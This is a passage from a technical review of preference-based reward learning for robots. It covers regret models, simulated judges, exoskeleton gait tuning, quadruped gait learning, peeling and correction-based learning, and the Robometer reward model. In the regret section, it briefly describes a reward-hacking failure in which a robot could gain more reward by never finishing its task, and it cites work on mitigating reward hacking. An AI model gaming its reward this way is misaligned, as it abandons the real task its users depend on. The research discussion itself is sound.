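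The gap was wider on a task in which the arm had to put a nut on the right-hand of two pegs as quickly as possible. On a measure that combines success with speed, FPL scored 1.19, while the methods that used overall choices scored 0.67 and 0.73. All three nearly always got the nut onto the peg, but FPL took about 253 time steps and the others took more than 390. The starting demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. FPL's policy received separate scores for speed and choice of peg instead of one overall score, so the operator could still request a fast placement on the right.

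Another comparison suggests that the kind of policy matters a great deal. Torne and colleagues took FPL's reward model, averaged its scores, and trained a policy to imitate attempts with high averages more strongly. This policy scored 0.83 on the peg task but succeeded only 18 per cent of the time with the bread and the can, far below the policies trained on overall choices. Another kind of policy based on the same judgements as this one succeeded 84 per cent of the time. However, the test removed the separate scores and the policy's ability to respond to a requested score at the same time. A policy that responded to a requested average would show how much the richer labels contribute by themselves, but the experiments don't include one.

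FPL also does not specify how to trade one criterion against another. The operator has to choose the scores to request, which Torne and colleagues list as a limitation. If the arm cannot be both fast and careful but the operator requests high scores on both, the policy determines the compromise. People find it hard to choose between the two toast attempts overall, but their choice is direct evidence of which compromise they want.

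### Outcomes or decisions

Even someone with a single, settled goal can judge a clip in more than one way. The Bradley–Terry model, as most researchers use it, assumes that people compare the reward collected during each clip. For a short segment this sum is the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. With β set to 1, the two models are

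$$P_{\text{return}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r \,-\, \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right)}}, \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) \,-\, \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right)}}$$

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest available once the robot has committed to action $a$. Each term is the advantage with its sign reversed, and Hejna and colleagues later built Contrastive Preference Learning on this model. If chance plays no part, the values in the middle of the segment cancel:

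$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Bigl(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Bigr)$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts safe and drives at the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but only scrapes the wall. Suppose a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 5.

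| | Partial return | Best return from the start | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car about to crash | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car that escapes | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model gives the car that is about to crash a 0.99 probability of being preferred, because nothing bad has happened to it yet, while the regret model gives it a probability near zero.

The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Ana and Ben, who gave identical error-free answers about deliveries, would give different answers if they judged by regret. For Ana, hurrying has an average return of 0.9 and going slowly has 0.8, so hurrying has no regret and going slowly has a regret of 0.1. For Ben, going slowly is best and hurrying has a regret of 0.05. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the correct optimal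 policies, even if people make no mistakes. But to judge by regret, Ana would have to prefer a recording in which the robot hurried and spilled the coffee to one in which it arrived slowly with a full cup. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the screen presents the question.

The researchers recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a grid to see which model fits real choices. Each move cost a dollar or two, coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Since everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip. After they removed participants who misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

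The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are roughly equivalent to giving each answer a probability of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because people could also answer "same", and any model's loss on that answer is at least 0.69. In a separate check, Knox and colleagues found that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the vehicle ended better placed than it started, which the partial-return model cannot explain.

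The better fit also led to better policies when answers were scarce. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs purely to improve the partial-return model's results, and without that batch its policies were worse than random movement.

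Regret is harder to compute, however, because it requires finding the best possible behaviour under every reward function the program evaluates. Knox and colleagues could only approximate this, using a reward with six features. People also need some idea of the best behaviour to judge by regret. *SP3O* (2026) therefore proposes a model between partial return and regret, which requires people to know less about the task than regret does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program models their choices using partial return. The program then learns each action's advantage and uses it as a reward. This can be harmless in principle, because the best action in each state has an advantage of zero and every other action has less. But comparing clips of equal length leaves a constant in the scores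 undetermined. If that constant makes every score slightly too high, the robot can get more reward by never finishing the task.

### What a simulated judge misses

The choice between these models affects most of the experiments in this field, because the programs that stand in for people usually pick the clip with the higher return. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared such a program's answers with human ones and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one maze, for example, the person considered which way a four-legged robot was heading, but the program did not.

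That paper's method gives each moment in a clip its own weight and lets the reward depend on what came before. In recordings of a four-legged robot, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. Trained on human answers, the method scored an average of 49 on four maze tasks, compared with 20 for the standard model, which adds up step rewards equally, and 59 for training on the true reward. The human judges were the researchers themselves, who were experts and knew the tasks well. In simulated tests by Taranovic and colleagues, the method's lead over a standard step-by-step score was much smaller. Such a method has less to learn from a simulated judge that weighs every step equally.

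The volunteers who trained the window-opening robot for Cao and colleagues could see each segment's return on screen, but most chose the segment with the lower return when the other looked clumsy or indirect. They might have been judging by regret or by smoothness, which the task's reward left out. Knox and colleagues could rule out the second explanation more easily because they had taught their participants the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses the problem by having its simulated judge compare complete trajectories rather than judge by partial return.

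People also judge what a robot is likely to do next, based on how capable they think it is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road that avoids it. Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 points if the car drives well and −10 if it makes a mistake, and the long road is worth 0. Someone who expects a mistake one time in ten values the cliff road at 8 and prefers it. If the trained car actually makes mistakes six times in ten, the cliff road is worth −2, so training on that preference led the car to take the worse route.

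This model keeps the regret formula but replaces the best possible policy with the policy that the person expects the robot to follow. In a human study, giving people different impressions of the robot's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, preferences based on an assumption of perfect future behaviour often led to worse policies than preferences based on a realistic view of what training can achieve. People may therefore need to know something about the robot's abilities, even if they never have to explain their choices.

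### Changing the question

If people can judge in several ways, the designer can try to get them all to judge the same way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret shifted their choices towards the measure shown. This works only if the designer already knows the reward, so the researchers also tried methods that don't require knowing it.

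Training people to calculate either partial return or regret clearly affected how they then judged the same game. When they moved to a new game with different rewards, only the training in partial return carried over. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them. Even so, the regret model fit untrained people's choices in the new game better than the partial return model fit the choices of people trained in partial return. This suggests that people naturally judge by regret even though they find it hard to calculate.

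The easiest method was to change the wording of the question. Some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The question about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. The question about decisions produced a smaller shift towards regret, perhaps because people were already close to it, and this shift could have been chance. In both cases the program learned a good reward function from the answers more often. The exact effects are uncertain because there were only nine people per question, and the results were mixed in a version of the game with random events.

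These experiments weaken the idea that a choice simply reflects a fixed preference. They also suggest a simple way to improve comparisons: a designer can state the standard in the question and still collect one-word answers. A similar effect may have been involved in the pilot study by Basu and colleagues, in which people's estimated reliability rose when they also named a feature. But clarifying whether a question is about outcomes or decisions does not settle how to weigh hygiene against dropped toast.

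### Close calls and mistakes

People who agree on the standard still make mistakes, especially when two clips are nearly equal. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated judges in *B-Pref* to measure how much each kind of imperfection matters. Each judge differs in one way from a perfect judge, who always picks the clip with the higher return.

| Judge | Departure from the perfect judge |
|---|---|
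| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |
| Allows ties | Answers "equal" when the returns are close |
| Skips | Gives no answer when both returns are low |

In a 50-step clip, the short-sighted judge puts about two-thirds of the weight on the last ten steps. Lee and colleagues tested the judges with the 2017 method and with PEBBLE on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly with the noisy and mistaken judges. But on the difficult four-legged walking task, judges who allowed ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the perfect judge.

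The loss function suggests why a tie can be more informative than a correct choice. Suppose two clips have returns that differ by 0.1. If the perfect judge picks the better one, the loss is 0.64 when the model predicts the true difference and 0.05 when it predicts 3, so training pushes the predicted returns apart until other answers counteract this. If the judge calls the clips equal and the program counts half a vote for each, the loss is 0.69 when the predicted returns are equal and 1.55 when they differ by 3, so training keeps them close together.

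This also supports choosing questions well. When the program asked about the pairs it was least sure of instead of random ones, the judge who allowed ties called more of them equal, yet the four-legged robot walked better. A close pair can still teach the program something, as long as the person can say it is close.

Human error rates seem to be similar to those that Lee and colleagues simulated. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) measured mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of human answers. Mistakes at that rate made little difference in most of the games but significantly harmed learning in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. But all the simulated judges in *B-Pref* base their choices on the return, so a method that works with them may still fail with people who consistently judge by something else.

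### People who want different things

So far each robot has had one standard to learn, but a robot in a shared office or a product with many owners has to deal with several. Suppose that seven people in ten prefer the slow arm that stays away from the laptop, three prefer the fast one, and all of them are certain. If the program pools their answers, it gets a 70 per cent preference for the slow arm and infers a difference in return of 0.85 at β = 1. One person with a mild preference and frequent doubts would produce the same data. The Bradley–Terry model treats the disagreement as uncertainty, and a robot trained on the result will always go slowly, which suits only the seven who prefer the slow arm.

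Learning a separate reward function for each person avoids this, but each person must then give enough answers to train one. Each user's policy may also need separate testing, a serious burden for products such as powered exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise in which a few reward models serve everyone.

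The method, PREC, first trains a shared network on everyone's recordings, without using any preferences, to predict how each action changes the robot's state. It then sets up two, three or five reward models on top of this network. It repeatedly assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their answers, then retrains each model mainly on the answers of the people assigned to it. Everyone else's answers keep a small weight, so that a model with only one or two people does not fit their mistakes too closely.

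Assigning a person to a group takes far less information than learning that person's reward from scratch. Choosing among three groups takes at most 1.6 bits. If two groups are equally large, and the first group's model gives a person's answers an average probability of 0.7 while the second's gives them 0.6, then after 50 answers the odds favour the first group by more than 2,000 to 1.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users. Each user had their own weights for three qualities, such as stable posture, steady direction and keeping to a target speed, and labelled 50 or 100 short segments individually as "good" or "bad". The experiments did not use comparisons, although the same grouping could work with them through the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers measured the average satisfaction of all users, the average among the least satisfied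 30 per cent, and a geometric mean that penalises inequality.

When the labels had no errors, the versions with three and five reward models did best on all three measures. They beat a single pooled policy and methods that modelled each user separately, which had too few labels per person. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers introduced errors based on the *B-Pref* judges into 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. Much of the gain on some robots came from the shared network. For a one-legged hopping robot, replacing that network lowered average satisfaction from 0.77 to 0.64.

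The simulated users may have been easier to group than real people. Each one applied fixed weights to the same three qualities, but real people can care about different qualities or change their minds, and some may judge decisions while others judge outcomes. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

Separate criteria could reduce the disagreement before any grouping starts. Two people who disagree about which attempt at plating toast was better may still agree on which was faster and which was cleaner. FPL could then pool their judgements on each criterion, and only the requested scores would have to differ. If people disagree about what "careful" means, the program would still need a record of whose judgement it was using.

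## Comparisons on physical robots

Disagreement between people matters less when a robot serves only one person. One example is a lower-body exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves its wearer's legs. The wearer can feel that one way of walking is more comfortable than another, but would struggle to say that the pelvis should tilt two degrees less. Comparisons should therefore suit this case well.

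### Tuning an exoskeleton by feel

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) worked with Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints for people who have lost the use of their legs. They measured how much energy wearers used, but this did not indicate comfort because Atalante does the work of walking. So after each walk, they asked the wearer whether it was better or worse than the one before.

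Their program, CoSpar, does not use reinforcement learning. An optimisation program had already computed a library of stable gaits, so CoSpar only has to learn how much the wearer likes each one, which is the gait's *utility*. Its belief about the utilities is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which similar gaits tend to have similar utilities. Before any answers, the correlation between the utilities of gaits $x$ and $x'$ is

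$$k(x, x') = e^{-\|x - x'\|^2 / (2\ell^2)}$$

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. If ℓ is 3 centimetres, the utilities of two step lengths have a correlation of 0.95 when they are 1 centimetre apart and 0.25 when they are 5 centimetres apart. An answer about one step length also changes the estimated utilities of nearby lengths, so the wearer does not have to try every length.

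CoSpar chooses the next gait by *Thompson sampling*. It draws one utility function at random from its belief and runs the gait with the highest utility. Gaits that are probably good come up often, uncertain ones come up sometimes, and gaits that are almost certainly bad hardly ever do. Choosing by information gain could reveal more about the whole library, but the wearer would have to walk in more gaits they dislike.

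Three able-bodied people each took 20 walks, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Besides choosing between gaits, they could ask for a longer or shorter step. CoSpar recorded each request as another comparison, in which the requested gait was preferred to the one just tried. Afterwards, each person walked with the step lengths that CoSpar rated best, worst and about average, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them in the predicted order. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 216, but telling the best gait from the worst is an easy test.

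The next version, LineCoSpar, tuned six settings at once: the length, duration, width and height of the step, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Ten values for each setting give a million possible gaits, too many for CoSpar to update its estimates between walks. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had the program draw a random line through the gait it currently rated best before each walk. It then considered only the gaits on that line and those already in its data, which came to at most 68 gaits by the 30th walk with ten points on the line. They also replaced Thurstone's normal curve with the logistic one, which worked better in their tests.

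Six people who had never worn an exoskeleton each took 30 walks in about an hour, again with the option of suggesting changes. Each then compared the program's top-ranked gait with four random ones. Four people preferred the top-ranked gait every time, one did so three times and one only once, for a total of 20 out of 24 comparisons. Beating random gaits shows only that the program had found a good region of possible gaits, not the best gait. Suggestions had sped up learning in simulation, but the researchers did not test anyone without them here, so the trial cannot show how well comparisons alone would have worked.

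The researchers also looked for a mechanical explanation of the choices. In a statically stable gait, the body's centre of mass stays above the feet throughout the step. In a dynamically stable gait it does not, and balance depends on where the next foot lands. A measure that favours dynamic stability predicted all of two wearers' choices but only 12.5 per cent of a third wearer's. A measure that favours static stability predicted all of the third wearer's choices. These wearers chose consistently by a standard they never had to name, and no single gait would have suited them all.

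Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, wanted to map a wearer's preferences across all the gaits instead of finding one good gait. This calls for information gain, which sends the wearer into parts of the range that CoSpar would avoid. To limit the discomfort, wearers also labelled every gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and "very bad" meant that they never wanted to repeat it. The program keeps a gait on its list only if

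$$\mu + \lambda\sigma > b$$

Here μ is the gait's estimated utility, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $b$ is the utility below which a gait counts as very bad. A negative λ excludes doubtful gaits. In the exoskeleton trials λ was 0.45, so doubtful gaits stayed on the list and a wearer might still have to try a bad one. A label with four possible values can carry up to 2 bits, twice as much as a comparison. But Li and colleagues expected labels to be less reliable, because the wearer has to remember every earlier gait to label consistently.

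Three able-bodied people each took 40 walks. The program learned from the first 30, which covered less than 2 per cent of the 1,750 possible gaits, and then predicted the labels of the last ten. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's label, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every label except "very bad". The maps showed that all three people disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll and pitch but disagreed about step length and duration.

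None of the wearers in these three studies was paralysed, although Atalante is meant for people who are. Someone with paraplegia may feel less of what their legs are doing, and might judge a gait by balance or upper-body movement. Both later studies call for trials with paraplegic users.

### Two-legged robots

When a robot walks by itself, the operator watches the gait instead of feeling it. *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (2020) extends LineCoSpar from choosing finished gaits to tuning the optimisation that produces them. Engineers normally adjust the optimisation's parameters by hand until the robot walks well, but here the operator only compared walks. The robot learned to walk robustly even though the optimisation's model left out the springiness of its legs. Earlier solutions to that problem relied on sophisticated models. Of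 the walking studies, this comes closest to using comparisons alone, since it used neither suggestions nor labels.

*Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (2021) tuned the controller that keeps a walking robot close to its planned movement. The controller's gains set how strongly it reacts to deviations. If they are too low, the robot drifts, and if they are too high, it shakes. The study tested AMBER, which moves in a single plane, and Cassie, a more complex robot that moves in three dimensions. The operator watched each set of gains for about a minute, said whether the robot behaved better or worse than with the previous set, and labelled the behaviour very bad, neutral or very good. Tuning took 50 rounds over one hour on AMBER and 100 rounds over two hours on Cassie. The researchers stopped once they had seen behaviour that satisfied the one operator,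 so these counts don't measure how long it takes to find the best gains.

### Four-legged robots and the shortage of useful pairs

The walking studies so far tuned a few numbers. Training a neural network to walk takes many more human comparisons, and the pairs are often too similar to judge because a policy that improves in small steps keeps producing much the same gait.

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, deal with this by comparing different policies. Each time the reward model changes, their program trains a new policy from scratch. It then pairs a recording of the new policy with recordings of older ones. A second network learns from the "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs a person could judge. The policy's reward combines the two:

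$$r = 0.4\,R_{\text{preference}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{distinct}}$$

The second term is high when a person could easily judge between the new policy and the earlier ones. Choosing questions by information gain also favours easy pairs, but it can only choose among existing recordings. DAPPER trains the robot to produce behaviour that is easier to compare.

The researchers worked in simulation with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Constraints made the robot walk forward at about 1 metre per second without collisions under every policy, so the comparisons only had to determine style, such as body height and the timing of the legs. A program answered the queries by choosing the gait closer to a target, or "can't decide" when the two were about equally close.

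Five people helped set that threshold. Each judged 105 pairs of videos against a reference video, taking about 7 seconds per pair. They could not decide on around 60 per cent of the most similar pairs, but they could judge all the pairs with large differences. None of them had to decide how ANYmal should walk, so the experiment measured how well people can apply a standard someone else has chosen.

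With the strictest of the three thresholds based on these results, DAPPER learned the target gait within 2,000 queries, but the ordinary method did not. Kadokawa and colleagues estimate that DAPPER needs about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods, though still hundreds. It trains a new policy for every ten queries, which takes 12 to 13 minutes. At that rate, 300 queries would take almost seven hours, including only 35 minutes of the person answering.

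In another test, the language model GPT-5 compared pairs of videos using three still frames from each. With pairs from the ordinary method, 62 per cent of its choices were right, and the policy learned almost nothing. With DAPPER's pairs, 85 per cent were right, and the policy reached the target. The prompt specified exactly what to measure, so the test depended more on how accurately GPT-5 read the frames than on its judgement.

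The researchers ran a crawling gait learned in simulation on a real ANYmal. This shows that the policy works outside the simulator, but the preferences used to train it came from a simulated judge.

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate criteria, for a simulated Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. The language model GPT-5-mini compares numerical descriptions of two trajectories and picks the better one separately for speed, stability and smoothness. A reward model learns a score for each criterion, and the program adds the scores using weights the researchers chose.

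The language model's overall verdict matched an expert's hand-written reward on 63 per cent of pairs. With a separate prompt for each criterion and a majority vote over repeated answers, it matched the corresponding part of that reward on 88 per cent of pairs for speed, 76 per cent for stability and 98 per cent for smoothness. These figures have different reference standards, but the gap supports the view that it is hard to judge several qualities in a single verdict, even for a language model.

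MAPL rewards the robot for changes in the combined score $\sigma$:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

If the robot walks indefinitely and later rewards count less by a factor γ per step, the total works out as

$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} r_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\sigma(s_t) \;-\; \sigma(s_0)$$

The first term is the ordinary return from the scores, multiplied by a positive constant, and the second depends only on where the robot starts. The change therefore makes the best policy easier to learn without altering it. With this reward, 500 judged pairs were enough for the robot to follow speed commands on flat ground, slopes, stairs and obstacles about as well as it did with the expert's reward, and sometimes better.

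The researchers themselves set much of the standard for judging trajectories. In their prompts, for example, they said that even small changes in body height should count against a trajectory, and they gave smoothness more weight on stairs than on flat ground. MAPL has not yet run on a physical robot. So neither study shows a physical four-legged robot that learned its gait from people's own preferences.

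### Peeling with a knife

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a knife-equipped Kinova arm to peel potatoes. People can see whether a peeled potato looks good, but a formula for this would have to cover the thickness, evenness and continuity of the peel.

The robot arm first learned to peel by imitating 50 to 200 strokes that a person had steered by remote control. It also measured the force on the knife, because a blade can slip or cut too deep. This starting policy succeeded on at least 60 per cent of peels. An expert's judgements were then used to improve the quality of the peels.

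The expert gave ratings rather than comparisons, putting each half-second of a stroke into one of six thickness categories and then scoring the whole peel for continuity, smoothness and defects. A program combined the labels and scores into a reward for every step. Twenty thickness labels over ten seconds can carry up to 52 bits, though neighbouring labels will often be the same, which lowers the total. A comparison of two whole peels carries at most one bit and would not show where the knife went too deep.

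The starting policy then stayed fixed while a small network learned corrections to its movements. The network imitated the recorded movements and gave exponentially more weight to those with a higher reward, so it could favour the best moments in the recordings but could not discover a new technique. In the final tests, the arm peeled cucumbers, apples and potatoes in all ten trials of each, and training on the expert's judgements had improved performance by up to 40 per cent. The before-and-after comparisons used only five trials each. Policies trained on one vegetable or fruit also worked on some others, succeeding in 9 of 10 trials on pears, 8 of 10 on daikon radish and 5 of 10 on courgettes.

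Lin and colleagues wanted to capture one expert's fixed idea of a good peel. An expert with a written scale can score consistently, which removes one of the main reasons for asking people to compare. Freeform Preference Learning, which had people compare a Franka arm's attempts on one criterion at a time, is better evidence for using comparisons in tasks like this.

### Treating a correction as a comparison

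Someone who takes the controls from a robot has also expressed a preference, because they chose their own action over the one the robot was about to take. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, turn each moment of such an intervention into a pair: the person's action $a_p$ is preferred, and the robot's proposed action $a_w$ is rejected. Training moves the policy's current action $a$ towards the first and away from the second by minimising

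$$L = g(s)\,\bigl(\|a - a_p\| - \|a - a_w\|\bigr)$$

The gate $g(s)$ sets how much the correction counts in state $s$. During an intervention, its target is the logistic function of the estimated return after the person's action minus the estimated return after the policy's current action. If the person's action has an estimated return 0.5 higher, the target is 0.62. If the policy has since learned an action with an estimated return 0.5 higher than the correction's, the target falls to 0.38. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards zero.

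A Franka arm used this method to learn three tasks while a person stood ready to take over with a hand controller. The arm started with a few successful demonstrations, and it also received a reward of 1 when a separate neural network judged the task complete. The table compares this method's success rate without human help to those of other methods that learn from interventions.

| Use of the interventions | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
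|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates them, without reinforcement learning | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| Learns from them as preferences, without the task reward (HACO) | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Adds them to the data for reinforcement learning (HIL-SERL) | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Also keeps the policy close to an imitation of them (SILRI) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL was clearly ahead only on the ball-pushing task. On the sandbag task, it differed from SILRI mainly when the person made cruder corrections, pulling the arm away from danger without moving it closer to the goal. SILRI's success rate then fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while OHP-RL's fell from 68 to 52. A method that imitates the corrections learns to copy the detour, whereas one that learns from preferences learns only that the detour was better than what the robot was about to do.

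Preferences alone were not enough to teach a robot arm to press a bell reliably. When Mo and colleagues removed reinforcement learning on the task reward from their method, success dropped from 100 to 34 per cent. The human corrections taught the arm to come down on the bell from above instead of hitting it from the side, but they covered only the moments when someone had stepped in.

The moment at which a person steps in is informative too. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. One set of pairs comes from after the intervention and ranks the corrected path above the path the robot had planned. Another comes from before it, on the assumption that the person liked what they saw less and less until they acted:

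$$V(s_1) > V(s_2) > \dots > V(s_{\text{intervention}})$$

Here $V$ is the value the person places on each state. One correction after a few seconds gives dozens of pairs, and the person doesn't have to answer any questions.

Since nobody can observe $V$ directly, Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values could identify where the person wanted the object to go and predict how soon they would intervene. Pairs from after the intervention were best for finding the goal. Comparing the two paths at 30 matching points gave an average error of 0.07, against 0.70 for comparing them as wholes, on a measure where 0 is perfect. Pairs from before the intervention were best for predicting its timing. In the runs used to choose the model's settings, their average error was about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the point-by-point pairs. A combination of the two did well at both tasks,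 including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

The training also used the true goal positions, so the pairs were not the only source of information. Because every recording in the timing test ended in an intervention, the test could not reveal false alarms. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

### What an answer costs

The raters in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per answer. The operators of AMBER and Cassie needed more than a minute, and people in the exoskeleton needed about two. At two minutes each, the 700 answers that trained simulated robots in 2017 would take more than 23 hours of walking.

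The studies in which people judged real robots therefore kept the number of unknowns small. Picking one gait out of a million takes about 20 bits, and the 29 comparisons in a LineCoSpar session can supply at most 29. The smoothness of the Gaussian process and the wearers' suggestions made up for answers that carried less than a full bit. Where the policy was a neural network, it was usually capable before the comparisons began. The peeling arm could already peel, Freeform Preference Learning started from a pretrained policy, and Cao and colleagues' policies had finished training in simulation before they reached a real arm. Even in Sadigh's driving simulator, the program's initial belief favoured sensible driving.

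The behaviour also has to be safe enough to try. Kim and colleagues warn that learning while the user is present can expose people and hardware to unsafe behaviour early in training. The exoskeleton's gaits came from a library of stable ones, and wearers could end a walk at any time. The Franka arm had a person ready to take over. In each case, engineers had solved most of the problem of walking or handling objects before people made any comparisons.

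Assistive robots provide the best evidence against relying on comparisons. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, adults with paralysis took an average of 44 seconds over each comparison and finished only about a quarter of them, while their comments took just a few minutes. That robot also had only a few settings, but people can name them. A person can ask a robot to slow down, whereas few exoskeleton wearers could ask for the right amount of pelvic roll.

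## Machine-made comparisons and general robot reward models

At two minutes per answer, one person would need almost four years without a break to make a million comparisons. A program can make them far faster from recordings that show which attempt went better. If one video shows a robot putting a cup on a shelf and another shows it dropping the cup, the program can record the first as better without asking anyone. With enough of these pairs, researchers can train one reward model for many robots and tasks.

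Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues did this in *Robometer*. Their reward model, also called Robometer, takes a video and a written instruction and gives each frame a score. It builds on a vision-language model (VLM) with about 4 billion parameters. The training data contain just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including about 37,000 videos of people working in kitchens. Most of the trajectories are successful demonstrations, but about 140,000 come from collections that mix successes with failures.

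### Three ways of making pairs

Some pairs contain a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. When evaluators had already scored how far each attempt got, the program labels the higher-scoring attempt as preferred.

Other pairs compare a video of the right task with a video of the wrong one. The program might take a video of a robot opening a drawer and another of a robot folding a towel, pick one of the two instructions, and label the video that matches it as preferred. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same collection, which makes the reward model less likely to rely on the look of the room, a mistake known as causal confusion.

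A third kind of pair needs only one successful video. The preferred version plays forwards, while in the rejected version the program plays some of the frames backwards, so that the cup seems to leave the shelf again. Robots that are still learning often undo their progress in this way.

These pairs still depend on human judgement. Operators decided which demonstrations to record, and evaluators scored some of the failures. Liang and colleagues also watched ten videos from each collection to mark when the task was really finished, which took about two minutes per collection.

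### Progress, preference and success

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}}$$

The progress loss trains the model to predict the score that the robot will use as its reward. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the second of eight frames has a target of 0.25. Every frame in a video of the wrong task has a target of 0, and in a rewound video the targets fall as the action runs backwards. The success loss trains a separate output that estimates whether the task is complete.

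Failed attempts are hard to use in this scheme. If a robot carries a cup to the shelf and then drops it, nobody can say whether it got 40 or 80 per cent of the way. The preference loss avoids the question, because it needs to know only that the attempt was worse than a success:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid \text{both videos, instruction})$$

This has the same form as the usual loss, but the probability comes from a network that looks at both videos together and classifies one as better. A Bradley–Terry model would instead score each video separately and compare the scores. Robometer's classifier could be inconsistent, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A, so it cannot supply a reward by itself. The robot uses the progress score, which the comparisons improve only because all three outputs share a network.

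### What the preference loss adds

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on videos from three institutions, in scenes that none of the reward models had been trained on. They report an average gain of 14 per cent in rank correlation over the best earlier models, and a relative gain of 32 per cent in telling successful attempts from poorer ones. The second figure seems to come from a ranking score of 0.66 against 0.50 for the best rival. Their tables give Robometer's score as 0.64, which would make the gain 28 per cent.

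The ranking score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.64 means 82 per cent of pairs are in the right order. The next table shows the effect of removing parts of the training. Its last column is the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts.

| Training | Ranking score | Gap between success and failure |
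|---|---|---|
| Progress loss, no preference loss | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Preference loss added, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full version, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full version without rewound videos | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Full version without wrong-task pairs | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Full version without pairs of better and worse attempts | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Full version with a Bradley–Terry loss | 0.33 | 0.24 |

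Adding the preference loss raised the ranking score from 0.31 to 0.54, even though the data contained no failures. Adding failed attempts to the data raised it further, to 0.64. The preference loss made little difference to how steadily the model's score rose during a successful attempt, which was already close to perfect with the progress loss alone. Comparisons helped mainly in judging attempts that go wrong, where progress labels are least useful.

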